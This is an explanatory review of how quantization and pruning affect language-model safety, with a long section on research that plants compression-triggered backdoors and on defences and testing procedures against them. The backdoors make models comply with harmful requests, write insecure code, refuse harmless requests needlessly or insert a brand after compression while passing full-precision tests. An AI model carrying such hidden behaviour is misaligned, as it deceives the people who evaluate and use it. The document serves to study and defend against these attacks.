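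The effect of 4-bit quantization may depend on how researchers ask the question. When Abbas and colleagues used cloze scoring, the share of "unknown" answers to ambiguous BBQ questions changed by no more than 0.8 points in seven of their eight models and rose by 2.6 points in the other. Some of those models rarely chose "unknown" even before quantization, so their share could not fall much. At full precision, Llama-3.2-1B chose it on 0.6% of the questions with cloze scoring, but on 47.8% when the options had letters.

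## Models built to misbehave only after compression

The behavior changes described so far were unintended. A malicious publisher could build a model that passes its tests at full precision and misbehaves once a user quantizes or prunes it. Researchers have built such models for most common compression methods.

### Many models, one compressed copy

Rounding turns many different models into the same compressed copy. With a scale of 0.1, both 0.06 and 0.14 become 0.1, and nothing in the copy shows which one it came from. Here are three versions of the earlier four-weight example, again with all inputs equal to 1:

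| Weights before rounding | Output | Weights after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, −0.31, 0.04, 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.1, −0.3, 0, 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.14, −0.26, 0.04, 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.1, −0.3, 0, 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.06, −0.34, −0.04, 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.1, −0.3, 0, 0.7 | 0.50 |

Suppose the model refuses a request when the output exceeds 0.52. The first two versions refuse and the third complies, but after rounding all three comply, including the second, which had refused by the widest margin. Pruning has the same property, because a deleted weight's old value no longer matters.

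Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For the usual quantizers, there are always models that share a quantized copy but give different outputs, so the copy must differ from at least one of them. The proof allows this difference to be tiny, and only experiments can show whether it can be large enough for a well-behaved model to have a harmful copy. The attacks below all make the bad behaviour depend on what compression keeps and the good behaviour on what it discards.

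### From image classifiers to chat models

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes attacks on smaller classifiers. One makes the network useless once it is quantized, and another makes the quantized network give a chosen label to any input that contains a hidden trigger. Ma and colleagues argued in 2023 that early attacks often failed once the network was quantized, and proposed a more reliable one, still for small image classifiers.

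Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended the idea to language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They altered each model so that it would misbehave when quantized with LLM.int8(), NF4 or FP4 (a 4-bit floating-point format). The ranges in the last column cover all three formats.

| Behaviour | Model | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
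|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | StarCoder-3B | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Secure code | Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Needless refusals | Phi-2 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 23.4–29.3% |
| Needless refusals | Gemma-2B | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |
| Replies naming McDonald's | Gemma-2B | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |
| Replies naming McDonald's | Phi-3-mini | 0.1% | 0.3% | 46.7–72.3% |

At full precision, both altered coding models write more secure code than the originals, which could attract users. The security scores cover only four Python vulnerabilities that the attack targeted, so they don't show that nearly all of the quantized model's code is insecure. Phi-3-mini had been through safety training, but the attack still worked on it. Its MMLU score was 70.7% originally, 70.6% after the alteration and 66.8% to 69.7% after quantization, so this test of general ability showed little sign of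 the attack.

Later attacks on the same simple formats were stronger. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared several attacks on Llama-3.2-3B. The quantized model refused 12.7% of harmless requests on average with the 2024 attack and 95.1% with the attack from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026).

### GGUF formats and the loss of refusal

The 2024 attack did not cover quantizers that search for the best scale or use a tuning sample. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that this added complexity does not protect users of the K formats in llama.cpp. They altered Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, and could target nine formats, from Q2_K to Q6_K, with one model. In Llama, quantizing to these formats cut the share of secure code from 100% at full precision to between 11% and 44%, and raised the share of replies naming McDonald's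 from 0.9% to between 24% and 86%.

They also tested whether quantization could switch off refusal in models with safety training. The table shows how often four such models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0% | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.7% | 14.7% | 93.3% |
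| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |

Ordinary rounding is very unlikely to explain these jumps, because unaltered Q4_K_M builds of both Llama models refused nearly every harmful request in Banterhearts's audit. The altered Llama-3.2-3B is the most troubling case for anyone who relies on a full-precision evaluation. It refused every harmful request before quantization, and its MMLU score afterwards was 61.2% instead of 61.3%.

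The attack only partly worked with other quantizers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ lowered the share of secure code from 96.0% to 42.6%, but only 1.1% of the GPTQ model's replies mentioned McDonald's, compared with 40.2% for the GGUF model.

### Pruning and more sophisticated quantizers

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, did the same for pruning, which no earlier attack on language models had used as a trigger. They altered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and pruned them with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda. They also pruned the unaltered models, so the attack's effect can be separated from that of pruning. The table gives harmful compliance for three of the models, with the altered model first and the unaltered one second.

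| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, 20% removed | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 / 7.7 | 93.0 / 9.3 | 93.0 / 22.0 | 86.7 / 17.3 | 50.7 / 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 / 7.3 | 93.3 / 6.7 | 92.3 / 16.3 | 36.0 / 14.3 | 19.3 / 18.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 / 3.0 | 91.7 / 2.3 | 80.7 / 3.7 | 89.3 / 5.0 | 70.7 / 17.0 |

Removing a fifth of the weights with Wanda made all three altered models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests. SparseGPT weakened the attack in several cases, probably because it adjusts the remaining weights. With the 2:4 pattern, the altered Llama complied barely more often than the unaltered one, so the attack added almost nothing to the damage from ordinary pruning. The other two behaviours varied even more. In these three models, the share of replies naming McDonald's rose from below 1% before pruning to between 4.7% and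 99.5% afterwards.

Attacks took longest to succeed against AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF I formats, which use a tuning sample. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) reports the first attack that works consistently on all of them, with high success rates in three scenarios. Seo and colleagues reran this attack on three models, but only in LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. None of the models showed the unwanted behaviour at full precision. After quantization, it appeared in 50% to 96% of replies in eight of the nine combinations of model and format, and never in the ninth.

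Translation models are vulnerable too. Dardini and colleagues altered two of them so that, once quantized, they swapped "friendly" and "hostile" in up to 85% of cases when translating synthetic military messages into Ukrainian, but never did so at full precision. The swap rate can depend heavily on the quantization format. When the attack targeted only 8 bits, one model swapped 86.4% of the terms at 8 bits but only 5.5% in NF4. The other swapped 84.0% at 8 bits, 46.3% in NF4 and 5.1% in two other 4-bit formats. The attack may therefore have little effect if the publisher guesses the user's format wrongly. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

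An attacker may not need to publish a whole model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only a small LoRA adapter and leaves the base model untouched. The paper also reviews attacks that compromise the quantization software, which could produce a harmful copy of a model even if its publisher is honest.

### What the demonstrations prove

These experiments show that a malicious publisher can hide harmful behaviour from full-precision tests, but not how often this happens. Researchers built all the altered models, and their papers describe no cases outside research. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because such an attack would go unnoticed unless someone tested the compressed copy. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face had no thorough testing or defences against such attacks.

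The experiments also give little evidence of how much refusal an unaltered model loses when compressed. Its rounding errors may raise or lower refusal, as in Kaya's builds, but nobody has chosen them to do harm. In three comparisons of altered and unaltered models, Seo and colleagues found that quantization changed layer outputs more in the altered models and concentrated the change in fewer directions.

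The attacks rule out the argument that an untested compressed copy can be trusted because rounding errors are too small to matter. They are also the clearest examples yet of a compressed model that keeps its general ability but loses its refusals.

### Defences

The most direct defence is to test the build that people will run. Dardini and colleagues point out that this would have exposed the behaviour in all their experiments. Testing a copy in another format is a poor substitute, because the translation model that swapped 86.4% of terms at 8 bits would have looked nearly harmless in NF4.

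Testing the quantized model reveals planted behaviour only if the test covers that behaviour. The researchers knew what they had planted, but a user who checks only refusal would approve a model that writes insecure code. A hidden trigger, as in the 2021 attacks on classifiers, would be even harder to find, because the quantized model could behave well on every prompt that lacks the trigger. Giving the original and quantized models the same varied prompts and looking for systematic differences would help find behaviour the user hadn't thought to test for, but not behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger.

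Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them can disrupt an attack even if no one has detected it. Egashira and colleagues used this method on Phi-2 and raised the share of secure code at 8 bits from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss on a programming test. A tenth of that noise raised the share only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's programming ability. The right amount also differs between models. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama-3.1-8B needed about a tenth of the noise that Qwen2.5-3B did. A user who doesn't know what the attack does can't easily tell whether the noise is sufficient. Kaya's Gaussian builds also suggest that noise can itself shift refusal by several points.

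Seo and colleagues compared noise with newer defences. QVec tries to reverse the overall shift that quantization causes in the weights, and QuantGuard changes whether individual weights are rounded up or down. Their own method, ReQOR, runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model to find the directions in which rounding changes each layer's output most. It then adds a correction that restores the original output in those directions. The small version corrects 32 directions per layer, and the full version corrects every direction found with the prompts. The table's middle column shows harmful compliance in Llama-3.2-3B under the 2026 contrastive-learning attack. The last column shows the average success of the attack by Zhan and colleagues in the eight combinations where it worked.

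| Defence | Contrastive-learning attack | Attack by Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 0.0% | 58.7% |
| QVec | 0.0% | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Noise, QVec and QuantGuard stop the older attack completely but barely affect the newer one, which doesn't depend on exactly how each weight rounds. QVec also lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 11 points on average, depending on the model.

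ReQOR's best results come from its full version, which increased the average size of the quantized models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB. The same models take up 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits, and a user with enough memory for the full version could run the 16-bit model instead. The small version adds only about 3% to the size, but it left Qwen2.5-7B complying with 22.0% of harmful requests in NF4 and 28.7% in FP4. Both versions need the full-precision weights to calculate the correction, so someone who has only the quantized file can't use them. Seo and colleagues have not tested ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it and tries to keep the damage from showing on harmless prompts.

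For pruning, Egashira and colleagues replaced the usual tuning sample with harmful requests and refusals. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, this cut harmful compliance from 36–89% to below 4% in all three models, but lowered general benchmark scores by 3 to 4 points. With Wanda, which uses the sample only to choose which weights to delete, compliance stayed above 86%.

Further training after pruning also worked, but only with the right data. Training the pruned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions left its harmful compliance high, while mixing in examples of refusal brought it close to zero within five training steps. Users can guess that refusal is worth restoring, but they would have no reason to train a model to stop mentioning a particular brand unless they had noticed the problem.

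## What is deployed and how a compressed copy can be tested

Hundreds of thousands of people and organisations run language models on their own machines. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, cites an internet scan that found more than 320,000 self-hosted services open to the public. Of these, 155,423 ran Ollama, a program that downloads GGUF files from its own library. The scan could not detect machines that aren't reachable from outside, so the real number is presumably much higher.

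Commercial services use compressed models too. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the advertised precision of 37 endpoints that serve Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

| Advertised precision | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 15 |
| 4-bit floating point (FP4) | 8 |
| Not stated | 10 |

Only four endpoints claim to run the 16-bit version. The one operated by Qwen's own developer is among the ten that state no precision.

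### Published files that don't work

Patodiya tested whether the files in Ollama's official library work at all. The test covered 305 builds, each 8 GB or smaller, of models that can write code. Patodiya gave each build 15 easy programming tasks, then gave those that failed nearly all of them a full set of 164. Seven builds (2.3%) solved at most six of the 164. All seven were among the 48 builds that were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters.

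Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and each library file matched its rebuild exactly, so none of the five was corrupt. llama.cpp can use a tuning sample to create an importance matrix, which shows which rounding errors matter most, but the makers of these files had not used one. Adding one raised the Q2_K build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 0 solved tasks to between 106 and 113. Yet the 1.5-billion-parameter version worked without one, so the recipe alone isn't enough to predict which builds will fail. In October 2026 the library was still serving the five files, with no warning on their pages.

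The broken builds produce text at normal speed, some of it fluent, without crashing or refusing. It therefore makes sense to check that a build works before testing how safely it behaves.

Wrong settings can make a working file look broken. Two community builds of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B came without a chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks with a generic template, and 98 and 101 with the right one.

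### What a signature verifies

A developer can sign a file cryptographically, which lets anyone check that it hasn't changed since the key holder released it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that these signatures cover the full-precision weights, while users often run a quantized file that someone else made. That person can sign the quantized file too, but the signature only proves who published it, so a dishonest publisher can validly sign a tampered copy.

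To verify that a quantized file comes from the stated original, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same file, bit for bit. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough information to do this. They all omitted the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, and the GGUF format has no field for it.

The environment in which a model is quantized affects the weights themselves. When Liu and Tsai ran the same version of llama.cpp on an Apple M4 and on a Linux machine, it produced different Q4_K_M files from the same original because the two compilers handled one arithmetic shortcut differently. About 0.22% of the weights differed, most of them only slightly.

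Publishers' recipes vary more, and in some repositories the publisher had stored certain tensors at a higher precision than the standard Q4_K_M recipe does, without saying so in the description. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the first four Q4_K_M files they tried using only the published description. Once they had the exact recipe and the right compiler setting, they reproduced three of the four. They could not recreate the importance matrix exactly, even from the same text, and using their own version changed 141 of 335 tensors in one file.

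Q4_K_M files of the same model can differ between publishers. Kaya's experiments suggest that rounding errors of the same size can move refusal in different directions, so a refusal test of one publisher's Q4_K_M file may not hold for another's. No published study seems to have measured how much refusal varies between such files.

An exact match doesn't prove that a file is safe. Patodiya's five broken files all matched their rebuilds. Liu and Tsai also acknowledge that if someone has altered the original so that it misbehaves after quantization, a faithful rebuild will reproduce the harmful copy.

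Signatures could still help with safety testing. A tester could sign a report that includes the file's hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. Users could then confirm that they had downloaded the build the tester examined, without rebuilding it.

### Whether users can detect a substituted model

People who use a hosted model have no file to check, and the provider could serve a quantized copy under the original's name. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect this from outside. Most of them failed:

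- Classifiers trained to tell an original model's replies from those of its 8-bit copy were right 49% to 52% of the time, which is no better than chance. The same kind of classifier distinguishes between different models about 98% of the time.
- Models asked about their own size or precision gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time.
- Benchmark scores hardly moved. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its FP8 copy scored 77.8%.
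- A statistical comparison of many replies detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time.

Token log-probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they vary with hardware and software, and the user needs a copy of the original model for comparison. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers in the study didn't return them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, which can certify which model is running. In their test, it reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but providers would have to adopt it.

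Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use a newer, more sensitive method. They ask an endpoint for random numbers or strings, because models have characteristic biases when generating them. When they compared the same model at different providers, the method flagged a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and low-level software. A flag shows that two services differ, but not whether either refuses less.

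Mei and colleagues instead test whether a provider secretly answers some requests with another model. Their method treats some 8-bit and 4-bit versions as legitimate. On replies of up to 30 tokens, it flagged the FP4 endpoints in at most 1.3% of simulated audits. On longer replies, it flagged the five Gemma FP4 endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits, but four of those five also did not apply the requested temperature, so the flags may not be due to precision.

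Customers who care about refusal can test it directly on the endpoint without knowing the model's precision. They should include some new prompts, because a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send them to the original model.

### Which version developers tested

Several recent open-weight models have no 16-bit release to compare with. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI did the later training of both models with the experts' weights, which are more than 90% of the total, in the 4-bit format MXFP4. The models therefore learned to refuse with rounded weights, because this stage included refusal training. OpenAI doesn't state a precision when it introduces its safety tests. The larger model's published file is 60.8 GiB for 117 billion parameters, so people who download it get the 4-bit version.

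Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also trains its models to run at 4-bit precision. Its *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives all benchmark results for the 4-bit version, though that statement doesn't mention safety tests. *Kimi K3*, the model card for a later 2.8-trillion-parameter model, lists MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that Moonshot applied quantization-aware training to K3 during supervised fine-tuning, when a developer trains a model on example replies, and in the stages after it.

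The published 4-bit file is the right reference for these models. Quantization-aware training keeps a higher-precision copy of the weights, but the developer is shaping the behaviour of the 4-bit model. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes a training system inspired by Kimi K2 in which the model generates its practice replies with real 4-bit weights, so the rewards reflect how the 4-bit model behaves.

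Third parties quantize these models again. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is a conversion of K3 from MXFP4 to another 4-bit format, with groups of 128 weights instead of 32. Its page reports four accuracy benchmarks, all within two standard errors of the original's results. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* converts an earlier Kimi model, whose official release also has 4-bit weights, and reports that the MMLU score fell from 89.62% to 89.05%. Both conversions add rounding errors even though the weights already had 4 bits. Accuracy scores don't measure whether the copies refuse as often as the originals.

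OpenAI argues that tests of an open-weight model should reflect how other people can modify it. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. By the same reasoning, developers should test the compressed copies that ordinary users are likely to run.

Regulators could ask for tests of the compressed copy. In the opinion piece *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) writes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, and proposes that every evaluation state the precision and configuration it covers. Ferrara doesn't discuss whether either law, or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires a new evaluation after compression.

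Ferrara also tested several quantized models and found that they still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions. When asked open questions, however, they produced stereotypes about 24% to 27% of the time. The rate hardly changed with the level of compression, so the results are weak evidence that compression caused the stereotypes. They are better evidence that short tests can miss a problem that open questions reveal.

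### A test for one build

A refusal test should compare a particular build with the version the developer evaluated. The procedure below largely follows Kaya's design, with changes based on problems in other studies.

1. Record the exact build and how it will run: the file's hash, the software, the chat template, the precision of the key-value cache and, for a mixture of experts, the number of experts per token. Run the reference version in the same software.
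2. Confirm that the build works, using perplexity or a few easy tasks.
3. Make an 8-bit copy of the reference as a null, which shows how much the labels change under a disturbance that should hardly matter. A format that rounds only the weights, such as Q8_0, is best, because LLM.int8() can itself shift refusal.
4. Choose harmful prompts that include jailbreaks and the languages users speak, along with harmless prompts in the same styles.
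5. Write down the main comparison and the equivalence margin, the largest shift that will count as negligible, before generating any replies.
6. Give all versions the same prompts, with randomness switched off, and let the replies finish. Kaya's judge and human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that hit the length limit, but on only 12.9% of the others.
7. Have a judge model label every reply. People should then check every pair of replies that the judge labelled differently, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which version wrote which reply.
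8. Apply an exact McNemar test and calculate a confidence interval for the net shift, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

The exact McNemar test uses only the prompts whose label changed. If compression has no net effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In the earlier example of 100 harmful prompts, six replies changed from refusal to compliance and four changed the other way. Ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 75% of the time, so the p-value is 0.75. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the split would be 60 to 40 and the p-value 0.057, which still isn't significant at the 5% level.

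A small test can miss a real shift, so the procedure includes an equivalence margin. Kaya set it at 5 points and treated two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the net shift lay between −5 and +5. In the forced-start test of the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, the interval based on the judge's labels was −3.0 to +3.0, which meets this criterion. The interval based on the human labels, which covered only part of the sample, was −9.1 to +10.7, which is inconclusive.

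A margin of 5 percentage points is too large for a model that rarely complies with harmful requests. If the original helps with 1% of them and the copy with 4%, the copy could pass a large enough test despite being four times as likely to help.

### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts, $n$, depends on the churn $\psi$ and on the net shift $\delta$ that the tester wants to detect:

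$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The constant 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real shift of this size 80% of the time. For a 5-point shift and 10% churn, the numerator is about 0.78 and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives about 310 prompts. More churn adds noise, so the test needs more prompts:

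| Net shift to detect | 10% churn | 18% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 140 |
| 5 points | 310 | 560 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,570 |

The exact test needs slightly more than these approximate numbers. Churn isn't known in advance, but a small pilot run can estimate it. Kaya's 4-bit builds had 8% to 18.5% churn in the forced-start test.

Showing equivalence takes a few more prompts. If the true shift is zero, a test needs about 340 prompts at 10% churn, or 620 at 18%, to have an 80% chance that the whole 90% interval falls within 5 points of zero.

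Some popular test sets are too small for this. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to reliably detect a 5-point change in over-refusal at either level of churn. AdvBench's 520 requests are enough at 10% churn, but they include no jailbreaks.

### Cheaper substitutes

Perplexity is a good test for broken builds. The five broken builds that Patodiya measured had perplexities 27 to 5,700 times those of their originals, while 4-bit builds of the same models had perplexities within about 5% of the originals'. But perplexity can miss a loss of refusal, and so can text-quality scores, as in the ten builds that Kadadekar identified as dangerous.

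Kadadekar proposes a screen based on how a model words its refusals. In that data, builds that had lost refusals also tended to drop their stock opening and to write longer, more varied refusals. The screen measures changes in four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly the openings are distributed, and the average length of a refusal. It combines them into an index:

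$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$, rescaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight $w_i$ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. For example, with four weights of 0.25 and changes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the index would be 0.15. An index below 0.10 counts as low risk.

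The screen rated 23 of Kadadekar's 45 quantized builds as low risk and flagged the other 22 for safety testing, including all ten of the dangerous ones. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out each build in turn, refitted the screen's weights and scored the missing build.

The screen caught all ten cases, but this is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same 45 builds, and warns that the screen needs refitting for other software. With ten cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. The share of unique openings alone identified nine of the ten.

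Kadadekar's definition of a dangerous build also favours the screen. It relies on the keyword rule, so a build that only rephrases its refusals could appear to have lost them and also trigger the screen, even though it complies no more often.

The screen doesn't save much work either, because it requires both versions' replies to harmful prompts, and a judge model can label those replies directly.

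### Inheriting results at 8 bits or retesting every build

It is reasonable to apply the original model's results to an 8-bit copy if only the weights are rounded. Kaya and Kadadekar both found shifts of less than 3 points in such copies. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) reports that the loss from 8-bit quantization stayed below 1% throughout a model's training, while the loss from 4-bit quantization of the same checkpoints reached 517%. These figures don't measure refusal, but they suggest that 8-bit quantization has a much larger safety margin than 4-bit.

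This case doesn't cover every model labeled 8-bit. The SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B was broken, and Qwen-2.5-7B got worse with an 8-bit cache. Fifteen of the OpenRouter endpoints are advertised as FP8, but the label doesn't show whether the provider also compresses the activations or the cache. Inheritance also depends on nobody having altered the original to misbehave after quantization, an attack that works at 8 bits too.

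At 4 bits and below, the case for retesting is much stronger, because neither the format's name nor its perplexity predicts what happens to refusal. The main obstacle is the number of builds. The publisher in Liu and Tsai's study offers one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, in 23 quantized formats. Testing each with 560 harmful prompts would produce 12,880 replies, which a graphics card can generate easily. But at 18% churn, people would have to check about 2,300 pairs of replies to cover this publisher's builds of one model.

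Publishers could reduce this work by having a judge label the replies from every build and having people check only the most downloaded builds and any with a suspicious shift. The judge may miss small shifts, but it should catch losses as large as the worst in the audits.
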